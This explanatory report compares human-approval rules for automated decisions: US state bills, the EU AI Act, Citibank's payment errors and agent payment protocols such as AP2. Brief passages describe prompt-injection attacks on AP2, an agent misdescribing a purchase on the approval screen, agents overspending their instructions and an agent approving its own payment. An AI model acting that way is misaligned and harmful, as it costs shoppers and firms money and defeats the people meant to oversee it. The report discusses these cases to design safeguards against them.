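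The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce thought, even after the changes, that the bill's definition of AI would cover decades-old control systems. The state board that licenses engineers also opposed the bill. On 28 May McNerney asked the Senate to move it to the inactive file, where bills wait without a vote. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) shows no later action, and the bill died at the end of the session without a full Senate vote.

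### Montana's risk policy

Montana's SB 212, the Right to Compute Act, mainly limits the government's power to restrict the private use of computers. As introduced, the bill also called for "shutdown capabilities" in infrastructure controlled by AI, according to the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025). Operators would have had to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports that legislators removed this requirement before the governor signed the act in April 2025.

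The enacted section, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires whoever deploys the AI to write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. The deployer may write the policy after the system is running, and a plan that meets federal requirements is enough.

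The law does not require anyone, licensed or not, to approve what the AI does. The deleted duty would have guaranteed that a person could take over, though it would not have required approval either. Many utilities will keep a manual override anyway because they want one for their own equipment. The duty would have mattered most for a company that removed its manual controls to save money.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

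The California privacy committee cited the EU AI Act in support of SB 833, but the Act's requirements are different. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop the system. Companies that use the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These people do not need a licence, and Article 14 does not require them to approve each action before it happens.

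EU lawmakers could have required approval, as they did in the same article for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. At least two people must normally confirm such a match before anyone acts on it.

The EU AI Act counts AI in electricity supply as high-risk when it is a safety component, which roughly means that it protects people, property or the infrastructure itself. Software that only picks the cheapest mix of power plants would probably not qualify. The duties for these high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

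### A dispatch change with two minutes to spare

Suppose a storm knocks out a transmission line and pushes the flow on a neighbouring line to 1,250 megawatts (MW), a load that line can carry for only two minutes. An AI system proposes a dispatch change, a new set of instructions to power sources. A battery at one end of the line would supply 100 MW less and a battery at the other end 100 MW more, bringing the flow down to 1,150 MW, which is safe. If nothing changes in time, relays will disconnect the line, which will overload others. The operator needs about 100 seconds to read the proposal, check that the second battery is charged and approve the change.

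| Text | Who must act | What happens to the change |
|---|---|---|
| SB 833 | Any human, if a state agency runs the control room | Waits for approval, unless the agency has used the exception |
| SB 1011, as introduced | A person, or a licensed engineer for an engineering decision | Waits for approval |
| SB 1011, May version | Whoever the commission chooses | Depends on the commission's standards |
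| Montana's SB 212 | Nobody | Can go ahead at once |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A competent, trained person who can intervene | Can go ahead unless that person stops it |

The original SB 1011 would have been the hardest to comply with. Dispatch is normally an operator's job, so it probably would not have counted as an engineering decision. If it had, the utility would have needed a licensed engineer available at all hours, and a certified grid operator may not be a licensed engineer.

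Article 14 suits this case better than it would a large bank transfer, because the operator can reverse a battery's output within seconds. The article would apply only if the software counted as a safety component, which is likely here because the change protects the line.

The choice between requiring approval and allowing intervention matters most when the operator runs out of time. Suppose this happens 100 times and the AI is right in 98 of them. An approval rule blocks all 100 changes, while a power to intervene lets them all through. If every wrong change does the same harm, and so does every blocked right one, approval is better only when a wrong change does more than 49 times as much harm as blocking a right one. If the AI is right in only 80 cases, the figure falls to four. This calculation leaves out cases where the operator has time to check, when having to press a button may make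 people check more carefully than watching a screen does.

An operator could also approve a standing instruction before the storm, much as engineers choose relay settings, and let the AI move up to 100 MW between the two batteries whenever the line exceeds its limit. SB 833 might have allowed this because it required approval of a "plan or action". The original SB 1011 would not have, because it banned high-risk systems from acting on their own. The May version would have let the commission decide where in the process human review belonged.

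## Large bank payments that passed several approvers

Banks already require a second person to approve large payments before they go out, much as SB 833 would have required a person to approve an AI system's plans. In August 2020, three people at Citibank approved a transaction that sent out about $900 million when the bank meant to send only about $8 million in interest. In April 2024, two people at the same bank approved an entry that credited a customer with $81 trillion instead of $280. No AI system made either mistake, but in both cases people approved what a screen showed them, as a bank officer would when approving a payment proposed by an AI system.

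### How a bank releases a large payment

Suppose a company asks its bank to wire $40 million to a supplier. One bank employee, the maker, enters the amount, the account and the date into the payment software. A second employee, the checker, compares the entry with the company's request. If $40 million is above the checker's limit, a manager, the approver, must also approve it before the software sends the money. Each of the three can stop the payment.

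People who approve large bank payments act on delegated authority and usually need no personal licence. The Federal Reserve's *Management Activities and Internal Controls* (2021), part of its examination manual, says that a bank's board should delegate daily business to officers and employees but remains responsible for the consequences. Directors who neglect that duty can lose their posts or face civil penalties. *Tier II Examination Objectives and Procedures*, an older checklist for examiners of large-payment systems, includes checking whether the bank keeps current lists of the amount each person may release.

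The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks. Its handbook *Payment Systems* (2021) calls for dual control and for separating the people who make payments from those who reconcile the accounts. It warns that a bank's operational risk "increases significantly" if the bank designs or enforces these controls badly. The handbook lets each bank set the number of approvers and their limits.

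Dual control, which requires a second person to approve a payment, protects against both theft and mistakes, but it works better against theft. A dishonest clerk has to recruit or deceive the second person, while a checker may miss an honest clerk's mistake because both misunderstand the software in the same way.

State commercial codes deal with the narrower problem of whether a payment order came from the customer. New York's rule, *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (New York State Senate, 2025), lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure for verifying orders. If the procedure is "commercially reasonable" and the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the customer even if a thief sent it. A judge decides whether a procedure is reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, the usual size, type and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the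 bank offered, and the procedures that similar banks and customers use.

The code does not require dual control, but a customer that refuses it can end up bearing the loss from a fraudulent payment. For example, a bank might offer a small firm a procedure, reasonable for that firm, in which two employees must approve each wire. If the firm finds this inconvenient, chooses a single password instead and agrees in writing to be bound by orders sent that way, the law treats the password as reasonable. The firm will then probably bear the loss if a thief steals the password. Since June 2026, an electronic record of the agreement has been enough.

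A genuine order for the wrong amount passes this test, which is a problem for payments that software agents start. The test also does not cover a bank's own mistakes, such as Citibank's in the Revlon case.

### Two boxes left unticked

The cosmetics company Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion from a group of lenders in 2016, and Citibank passed its payments on to them. According to *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022), the Second Circuit's appeal ruling on a payment error, some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a newer one on 11 August 2020, so Revlon owed them the interest to date. For convenience, it decided to pay every lender interest that day. It did not intend to repay any of the principal, of which about $894 million was outstanding.

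In Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, the easiest way to carry out the exchange, and perhaps the only one, was to enter it as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. Staff then had to direct the principal to a "wash account", an internal Citibank account, or Flexcube would send the money to the lenders.

The instructions required staff to set three fields to the wash account: FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. The maker, Santhosh Kuppusamy Ravi, set PRINCIPAL but left the FRONT and FUND boxes unticked. *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, a commentary by the law firm Lowenstein, describes the screenshot in the 2021 ruling, which clearly shows PRINCIPAL set to an internal ledger account, so the entry looked right to anyone who did not know what the other two boxes did.

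Citibank called its procedure "six-eye" approval because three people had to review the transaction. Ravi and the checker, Arokia Raj, were employees of Wipro, an Indian contractor, and worked only on Citibank business. The approver was Vincent Fratta, a senior manager in Delaware. All three believed that setting the PRINCIPAL field was enough to keep the money in the bank.

Flexcube displayed one more warning, that funds would leave the bank, and asked whether to continue, but it did not show the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so answering yes seemed correct. The wires went out at about 6 p.m., roughly an hour after Revlon's interest money arrived. Revlon had not sent any principal, so Citibank paid that part to the lenders with its own money.

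### Why three approvals were not three checks

Ravi, Raj and Fratta all relied on the same setting and misunderstood it in the same way. Raj could have caught a mistyped account number, because he would have known the right one, but neither he nor Fratta could catch a missing tick in a box they thought irrelevant. More care would have made little difference unless one of them had gone back to the instructions.

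Someone who knew nothing about Flexcube, its boxes or the wash account could have found the error by comparing the money coming in with the money going out. Revlon had sent about $8 million, and more than 100 times as much was about to leave.

As with the overdose at UCSF, extra checks add little unless they are independent. Suppose each of three people catches 70% of errors. If they judge separately, the share that all three miss is

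0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or 2.7%. If the same screen misleads all three about the same errors, close to 30% get through.

Most real teams fall somewhere in between. The next table assumes the screen hides some errors from everyone and each person has an independent chance of catching the rest. Each person still catches 70% of all errors.

| Share of errors the screen hides from everyone | Missed by one person | Missed by two | Missed by three |
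|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 30% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| 20% | 30% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

When a fifth of the errors don't show on the screen, a third approver reduces the share missed by only about one percentage point, and a fourth reading the same screen would reduce it by even less. But a fourth check that used different information and caught 70% of the remaining errors would cut the share missed from 20.2% to about 6%. A bank that can afford one more check should therefore usually choose one that uses a new source of information.

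Approvers' checks can also stop being independent when people trust their colleagues and check less carefully. A manager who sees two names already on a payment has a reason to read it quickly. Suppose the screen hides nothing, but the second and third people each catch only 40% of the errors that reach them. The team then misses 10.8% of errors, four times the 2.7% that a bank would calculate from testing each person alone.

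The 70% figure is invented. At Citibank, the three men's individual catch rates hardly mattered, because the screen hid this kind of error from all of them.

### Two years to recover the money

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked the lenders to return the principal. According to the law firm Choate (2022), lenders who had received about $385 million agreed. Investment managers for the others refused to return the rest, which American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case* puts at $504 million. They had a strong reason to refuse, because Citibank had repaid them in full when Revlon looked insolvent and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value.

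In February 2021 Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the managers could keep the money. He relied on New York's "discharge-for-value" rule, which lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a real debt if the creditor did not know about the mistake. Furman found that the managers had believed the payment was intentional, partly because such a sophisticated bank seemed so unlikely to make an error of this size.

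The Second Circuit overturned the judgment on 8 September 2022 and sent the case back to Furman. It ruled that the managers had notice of the mistake and that the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment, since the loan was not due until September 2023. There were several warning signs. Revlon had to give written notice before repaying early, and the lenders had received none. Four days before the wires, Revlon had offered to exchange other debt to avoid having to repay this loan sooner. All but one of the defendants had also just authorised a lawsuit alleging that Revlon was insolvent by as much as $1.71 billion.

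Citibank recovered its money, but reviewers cannot count on a court to reverse a mistaken payment. In the 1991 New York case that Furman followed, the debt was already due, and the lender kept the mistaken repayment. If Revlon's loan had been due the week Citibank paid it by mistake, Citibank would have had a much weaker claim against the lenders and might have had to pursue a nearly bankrupt company instead.

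### The $81 trillion credit

*Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (Gandel and Franklin, Financial Times, 2025) describes the second error, based on an internal account and two people familiar with the matter. In mid-March 2024, a sanctions filter blocked four payments totalling $280 to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. Citi soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen.

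The amount field on that screen was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but did not. A second official checked the transaction and also missed the problem, and the bank processed it at the start of the next business day. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the payment 90 minutes after it was posted. Citi reversed it several hours later, and no money left the bank.

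Citi confirmed the input error between two of its own ledger accounts and its reversal, but not the amount (Estrada, 2025, *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*). A spokesperson told Estrada that a payment of this size "could not actually have been executed" and that other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving the bank.

Fedwire's rules support that claim. Each Fedwire payment must be under $10 billion, so sending $81 trillion would take more than 8,100 payments. But a limit this high stops only absurd amounts. The Revlon wires went to many lenders and totaled less than $1 billion.

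Examiners already look for the conditions that led to this error. The FDIC's *Electronic Funds Transfer Risk Assessment* (2020) includes questions on whether a bank tests its back-up systems, whether staff need a supervisor's approval to use back-up equipment, and whether old or unusual items are waiting in temporary accounts. Citi's four payments had been stuck for weeks. Staff who rarely use a screen have little practice at recognising a normal entry on it, so a second person's check is probably least reliable on back-up systems.

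### Checking the balances afterwards

The third employee succeeded by looking at what the payment had done to the accounts, rather than at the payment itself as the first two had. Reconciliation, in which a bank compares its own records with other records, is a form of retrospective review. The FDIC wants staff who do not receive, process or send payments to balance the day's activity, and another department to compare the bank's records with statements from the Federal Reserve and other banks.

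An $81 trillion error is easy to find by checking the bank's total balances because it is larger than the annual output of the United States. If the same employee had typed $2,800 instead of $280, the totals would have looked normal, and staff would have found the mistake only by matching individual payments.

How quickly a bank finds an error matters as much as the error's size. Ninety minutes was soon enough to catch a mistaken entry between two internal accounts, but it would have been too late for a Fedwire payment, which is final at once. Citibank discovered the Revlon error the next day and had to ask for its money back. Banks can avoid part of this problem by comparing each loan payment with the money the borrower has sent before releasing it. Software could hold any payment that is much larger and show both amounts to the approver. A warning that about $900 million was leaving against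 $8 million received would have been far more useful to Ravi and his colleagues than the one Flexcube displayed.

Citi drew a similar lesson. Its chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the Revlon payment a "massive unforced error" and, American Banker reports, gave examples of manual processes that the bank needed to automate. After the 2024 error became public, Citi again said it was replacing manual processes with automated controls. Automation makes sense for copying $280 from one system to another, which a person should not have had to do. But in both cases poor software design made the error easy to make. Flexcube sent money out unless somebody stopped it, and the back-up screen came pre-filled with 15 zeros. Automating the typing while keeping such defaults could produce the same errors faster.

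People can still add a great deal when they get information the software lacks. In a callback, a bank employee phones the customer, ideally on a number already on file, to confirm an order. This is a much stronger check against fraud than a second look at the entry, because the entry may match a forged order in every field. The FDIC notes that standard bank insurance does not cover funds transfers, so banks usually buy extra cover, which may require callbacks.

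### How often checkers catch errors

The best public figures on errors like these come from a leaked internal Citi report seen by Gandel and Franklin, which counted 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023. A near miss is a payment that the bank processes for the wrong amount but recovers. Former regulators and risk managers told Gandel and Franklin that near misses above $1 billion were unusual at US banks. Banks do not have to report near misses, so there are no comprehensive figures for the industry.

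These counts don't show what share of large errors the checkers caught. Ten getting past them in a year could mean that staff made 20 and the checkers stopped half, or that staff made 1,000 and the checkers stopped 99%. To calculate that share, Citi would also need the number of wrong entries its checkers rejected before release, which the leaked figures do not include.

Regulators' penalties are only a rough guide to the quality of a bank's controls. The Revlon error led to large fines and orders for Citi to fix its systems. In 2024, regulators fined the bank another $136 million for failing to correct problems in risk control and data management. The regulators were judging how Citi runs its controls, which is easier to inspect than how many mistakes its approvers stop.

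Banks could measure the catch rate more easily than hospitals can. A wrong payment usually leaves somebody short of money, and reconciliation or a complaint then reveals it, whereas a patient may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong. If checkers reject 180 wrong entries in a year and staff later find 20 more that got through, the catch rate is at most 90%, because some errors may remain undiscovered. The OCC lists near misses among the figures that banks may report to their managers and boards, so a bank would mainly need to add a count of its checkers' rejections. It should count each payment screen separately, since a combined figure could look good even if checkers missed many errors on the back-up system.

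## Payments started by AI agents

When an AI agent shops or pays a bill for somebody, the approver is usually the customer rather than trained bank staff, as at Citibank. The customer may look at a phone for only a few seconds. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Wallet, which it developed with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. According to ENSafrica's *When AI Picks Up The Tab* (2026), users can ask the agent for running shoes within a budget, and it compares products, picks a shop and prepares the purchase. The user reviews the purchase and approves it with a security check, such as a fingerprint. The shop then charges a token, a substitute number that keeps the real card details from both the agent and the shop.

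OpenAI has indicated that later versions may let people delegate purchases within limits on amount, product type or time period. Users would then approve a rule instead of each payment, much as a clinician approves the settings of an insulin pump.

### Who authorised the payment

Suppose a shopper asks an AI agent for shoes under $100 and it buys a $300 pair. The bank sees a normal order made with a valid card or login. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference that a bank may see what the agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. The loss could fall on the shopper, the bank, the shop or the company that supplies the agent.

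In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E limit a consumer's loss from unauthorised transfers, typically to $50 if they report a stolen card or password within two business days. But a consumer who lets another person use their card or password generally bears the loss if that person overspends, until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. Regulators had relatives and co-workers in mind, and it is unclear whether software counts as a "person" under this rule. If it does, a shopper who shared a bank login with an agent that overspent on $300 shoes would probably have to pay for them and then try to return them.

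In the UK, Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons thinks the treatment of payments started by AI agents depends on three parts of the Payment Services Regulations 2017: the rules on consent, the payer's duty to follow the bank's terms, and who bears the loss from unauthorised payments. According to Vixio's *UK Government Seeks to Create Safe Space for Advancing Payments Technologies*, Regulation 67 requires consent for each transaction, which an agent acting alone bypasses. However, the regulation also lets a payer consent to a series of payments, so a standing instruction may be valid. It is harder to decide whether a particular purchase belonged to the series.

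Ben Charoenwong of the business school INSEAD compared the payment rules of India and five Southeast Asian markets. The Paypers' *Pine Labs launches agentic commerce research* reports that most of these markets have rules for fraud, but no market has rules that clearly cover an agent that uses valid credentials to make a purchase outside its instructions. Charoenwong suggests judging any scheme by whether the customer can prevent, pause and reverse an agent's purchase.

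### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, is now developing it further. AP2 gives shops and payment companies a signed record, called a mandate, of what the customer agreed to. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. A Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the company that supplies the card token or other means of payment. The digital signature lets each recipient detect later changes to its mandate.

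When the shopper is present, AP2's *Flow Examples* gives roughly these steps:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the final version with its price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that shows the shopper what they are agreeing to.
3. The shopper authenticates, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token.
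5. The shop compares the Checkout Mandate with the cart and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that cart.
6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

The trusted surface must run on ordinary code without a language model. This rule is sensible because an agent that controlled the screen could misdescribe the purchase during approval.

Shoppers can also set conditions for a purchase that the agent makes later, when they are not present. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". The agent repeats back its understanding of the request, and the shopper authenticates and signs "open" mandates containing the conditions. When the agent finds a match, it signs the final mandates with its own key and sends both sets. The shop and the credential provider then check the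 purchase against the shopper's conditions.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists limits such as a price range, a total budget, allowed payees, dates and the number of repeat payments. In its sample, the user lets the agent spend up to $200 at one shop within one hour, and the agent spends $199.

A shop that cannot tell whether a purchase meets a condition can return an error and bring the shopper back to approve it. Unlike most forms of escalation, this doesn't rely on the agent to notice its own uncertainty, but the shop has a reason not to ask because it wants the sale.

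### What a signature cannot prove

A signed spending limit caps the loss but doesn't ensure that the purchase is a good one. An agent with a $200 limit could pay $199 for shoes that another shop sells for $120, and the payment would pass every check. In another AP2 example, a user asks for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for at most $1,000. Software can check the price exactly, but someone has to decide which seats are close enough.

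Researchers have also attacked the steps before the signature. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested AP2 with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. It concludes that AP2 enforces correct signatures but cannot guarantee that the information behind a mandate can be trusted. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) adds that AP2 relies on two other protocols, one for messages between agents and one that connects agents to tools, so weaknesses in either can spread to AP2. Agents may also choose badly without any attack. Allouah and colleagues found in a simulated online shop in 2025 that AI models' purchases depended strongly on where a product appeared on the page.

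A shopper who reads the final cart can catch some of these errors, such as a wrong size, but probably won't notice that the agent left out a better offer. In this way, the shopper is like the doctors who read only the passages an AI system had cited.

Spending limits need careful programming. AP2 defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, and its full sample uses 20,000 for $200. But a shorter example on the same page gives a maximum of 100.50, apparently in dollars. If the shopper's screen treated the number as dollars and the checking software treated it as cents, or the reverse, the limit could be 100 times too low or too high. A similar confusion over units caused the antibiotic overdose at UCSF.

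AP2 lets an approved agent supplier sign with its own key after the shopper consents, so the signature may not be the shopper's. A bank that later disputes the payment would be relying on the supplier's claim that the shopper consented, and the supplier could be one of the parties at fault. AP2 leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others.

### Limits and consent in other schemes

Card networks are building their own controls. Visa launched Intelligent Commerce in April 2025, saying that shoppers could set spending limits and conditions, which Visa would help enforce using information the agent sends. Mastercard launched Agent Pay the same month, with tokens for agents it has registered and verified. A network can refuse a payment over the limit even if the agent malfunctions, whereas a malfunctioning agent can ignore a limit written only into its instructions. However, a network that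 sees only the shop and the total can't tell whether the agent bought the right item.

*Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026), by the British payments company GoCardless, describes a live trial of bank payments in September 2026 under the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. Donors to the charity Trussell set up a Direct Debit, a standing permission to collect money, while chatting with an agent. GoCardless' *What we learned building the UK’s first agentic bank payment* (2026) explains that donors enter their bank details in a secure form that the agent cannot read, and approve one-off payments in their own banking app.

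| Scheme | Who approves | Limits set in advance | Evidence of consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, shopper present | Shopper, for each purchase | Not needed | Signed mandates for the exact cart |
| AP2, shopper absent | Shopper approves conditions, agent signs the purchase | Price, budget, payees, dates | Signed conditions and the agent's signature |
| ChatGPT Wallet | User, for each purchase | Possible in later versions | Security check before the token |
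| GoCardless Direct Debit | Payer, once | Agreed amount and schedule | Payer's Direct Debit mandate |

Direct Debit offers the strongest protection after a mistake, because payers can cancel at any time and a guarantee covers wrong collections. But it suits regular payments to one organisation, so it is of little use to an agent that compares many shops.

### When the law requires the customer's approval

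EU and UK law already requires a form of customer sign-off called strong customer authentication. The payer must prove who they are in two different ways, such as with a fingerprint and a registered phone. For online payments, the approval must be tied to the amount and the payee.

In the EU, a bank may skip authentication for online payments of up to €30, but only until the customer has made five such payments or spent €100 since last authenticating. Payment companies with low fraud rates may skip it for payments of up to €100, €250 or €500, depending on how low their rates are. Repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee, and payments to a payee on the customer's trusted list, can also be exempt. The UK rules are similar, with limits in pounds. These exemptions would let an agent buy several €20 books without asking the customer to authenticate, but usually not a €600 coat.

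Merchant-initiated transactions (MITs), such as variable phone bills, can also go ahead without new authentication each time. The Council, which represents EU member governments, has adopted a position on the planned Payment Services Regulation under which agents could not use this route for purchases a customer had asked them to make (Berryman, 2026, *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*). A customer could still give a standing mandate to the merchant itself. AP2's version for absent shoppers would therefore probably need another exemption or a fresh approval in the EU.

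The UK is likely to loosen its rules. A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026) reports that the government will revoke the authentication requirements in the 2017 regulations so that the FCA can write rules focused on outcomes. HM Treasury's consultation *Modernising payment services regulation*, which closed on 6 October, asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need updating for agents. In Glenbrook's *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like*, Pinsent Masons argues that the rules need updating because legislators designed authentication for payments that people start themselves. Asking for a fingerprint 20 times a day would make a system much less convenient and might teach people to approve payments without reading the details.

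The FCA expects firms to decide for themselves whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent. Its November guidance also asks them to consider what liabilities they would take on, according to Albu (2026) in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. Firms must also work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. The regulator wants clear limits on agents, according to O'Hanlon (2026) in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*. None of these accounts mentions a fixed amount above which a person must approve a payment.

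The guidance holds the firm and its senior managers responsible even if another company supplied the AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* notes that the FCA can fine firms and bar individuals from regulated work. A ban is closer to losing a licence than anything most American bank officers face. The FCA will also extend its incident reporting rules to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). If firms report them consistently, the public may learn more about agents' payment errors than it knows about errors like Citi's.

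India has the clearest threshold for when a customer must approve a payment. In 2022 its central bank raised the limit for recurring payments without a second authentication factor to 15,000 rupees, and it later allowed 100,000 for some categories, such as insurance premiums. The customer must approve each larger payment. The rule covers mandates a customer has already registered, so it doesn't settle whether an agent may choose what to buy.

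Singapore's regulator is more cautious. The Straits Times' *Pay for goods or bills with an AI agent?* reports that Chia Der Jiun, who heads the Monetary Authority of Singapore, told consumers in November not to give agents their bank logins. He said there were too few safeguards to ensure that agents follow instructions. Some experts there want banks to assess customers' understanding before letting them use agents, as banks do for risky investments. Alvin Eng of the bank UOB warned that refusing some customers could be unfair.

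### Company payments

Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* says companies could use agents to manage cash and choose the cheapest route for a payment. An agent can do this without unlimited access to an account. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that agents don't need money of their own. In PYMNTS's *B2B Payments Already Have the Controls AI Agents Need* (2026), Ryan Taylor of the payments company WEX recommends controls like those on virtual cards, which are card numbers that a company can issue for one supplier, amount or period. The company sets the limit, and the card system refuses any payment above it.

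Large transfers need stricter sign-off. An agent can prepare a $40 million wire by matching the invoice to the contract, while two employees keep the power to approve and release it. If the agent also had an approver's login, it could give one of the two sign-offs itself, which would defeat dual control. Adding a second agent that runs on the same model wouldn't restore it, because both agents might misread the invoice in the same way.

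The law protects companies less than it protects consumers. Regulation E does not cover business accounts, and an agent with valid credentials will usually pass the security procedure that makes an order binding on the company. EU rules also exempt some secure corporate payment systems from strong customer authentication, so a company may have to rely on its own approval limits.

Most financial firms still leave decisions to people. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed UK firms in 2026. Legal 500 reports that 105 firms completed the full survey and 80% of them had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that humans make and carry out. The 80% figure may overstate adoption, because firms with AI projects may have been more willing to respond.

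### How often people approve

The best figures on approval prompts come from software development. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. This figure doesn't show what share of harmful requests they refused. If 99% of requests were harmless, users may have refused too many.

Anthropic also found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. That can work for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but it works badly for a bank transfer that is final within seconds.

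Before the live payment, GoCardless asked employees to try to break its agent. Over almost 400 conversations, some employees typed nonsense, invented emergencies or impersonated staff, and the agent either refused or returned to the subject of donations. These tests show how the agent handles obvious tricks, but not whether a distracted donor would notice a wrong amount.

### Choosing an approval limit

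A firm can choose a limit by comparing what approval saves at each payment size with what it costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm's agent proposes 2,000 payments a month and gets 0.5% of them wrong. The firm loses half the value of a wrong payment on average, because it recovers some of the money. Its approver catches 60% of errors, so approval saves

0.005 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.0015

or 0.15% of a payment's value. Each approval costs $5 of staff time, and wrongly rejected payments add about $0.25 in delays. Approval therefore breaks even at $5.25 ÷ 0.0015, or $3,500.

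| Payment size | Payments a month | Total value | Loss prevented by approval | Cost of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | 900 | $36,000 | $54 | $4,725 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 700 | $280,000 | $420 | $3,675 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 320 | $960,000 | $1,440 | $1,680 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 70 | $2,100,000 | $3,150 | $368 |
| Over $100,000 | 10 | $2,500,000 | $3,750 | $53 |

With a limit of $10,000, the approver reviews 80 payments a month, which are 4% of all payments but 78% of the money. The net benefit is about $6,480 a month. Lowering the limit to $1,000 covers 95% of the money but raises the number of payments to review to 400 a month, and the benefit falls slightly to $6,240. If the heavier workload cut the approver's catch rate from 60% to 50%, the benefit would fall to $4,850. The firm should therefore choose a limit between $3,500 and $10,000, closer to $10,000 if it expects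 its approver to tire.

With only an amount limit, an agent stuck in a loop could send the same $9,000 payment 50 times, losing up to $450,000 without any approval. The firm's payments under $10,000 come to about $61,000 per working day, so a daily cap of $120,000 would rarely delay normal business but would stop the loop after 13 payments at most. AP2's budget limit works similarly, as long as somebody outside the agent keeps the running total.

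Fraud also violates the assumption that errors are equally likely at every size. A thief who learns of the $10,000 limit will send an invoice for $9,900. The firm can respond by requiring approval for the first payment to any new payee, whatever its size, and for any change to a supplier's bank details. Calling the supplier to confirm helps only if the approver gets the phone number from a source other than the agent, which may have copied it from the thief's email.

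## Licensing the AI instead of requiring a human signature

A bank can let an AI agent make small payments by changing its own approval limits, but a hospital cannot let software prescribe just by changing its own policy, because the authority to prescribe comes from a state licence. Legislators could reserve that licence for people or create one for AI systems or the companies that run them. They could also rely on the FDA, which already approves some medical software as a device. The choice affects whom a patient can sue after a mistake and who can lose the right to practise.

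### The case for keeping the professional

In June 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies that treat AI as an "assistive tool" under physicians' oversight, not a decision-maker. They also want regulations that require physicians to lead any use of AI in health care, according to Pierce in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, argued in an article about Utah's prescribing pilot that patients have to trust the technology used in their care, and that this requires "meaningful oversight", as quoted by Henry in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*.

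The associations have a strong argument when they point out that a doctor can examine the patient, as the clinical officer in Nairobi did when she listened to the baby's heart. Their argument is weaker if it depends on doctors catching the software's mistakes, since the dermatology physicians stopped only about a third of the wrong answers they saw. Doctors and the companies that want to do their work also both have a financial interest in the outcome.

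### States that reserve the work for people

Illinois passed the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* in 2025. The Act allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy in the state, including therapy delivered by AI over the internet. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and notes, and may let it draft treatment plans if they review and approve them. The AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. The state's professional regulator can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing.

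The Illinois law exempts public self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, but it defines therapy broadly enough to include services that "improve" a person's mental health. A general chatbot that comforts a distressed user without calling itself a therapist could therefore be either exempt or regulated as therapy.

Sheppard's *AI In Psychotherapy* (2026), a law firm's comparison, shows how much the states differ.

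| State | May the public use an AI therapist? | May a licensed therapist use AI treatment plans? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | No, a licensed professional must provide therapy | Yes, after review and approval |
| Maine | No, a qualified professional must provide therapy | Yes, after review and approval |
| Rhode Island | No, a qualified professional must provide therapy | No, with limited exceptions |
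| Nevada | No | No, AI may generally do only administrative work |
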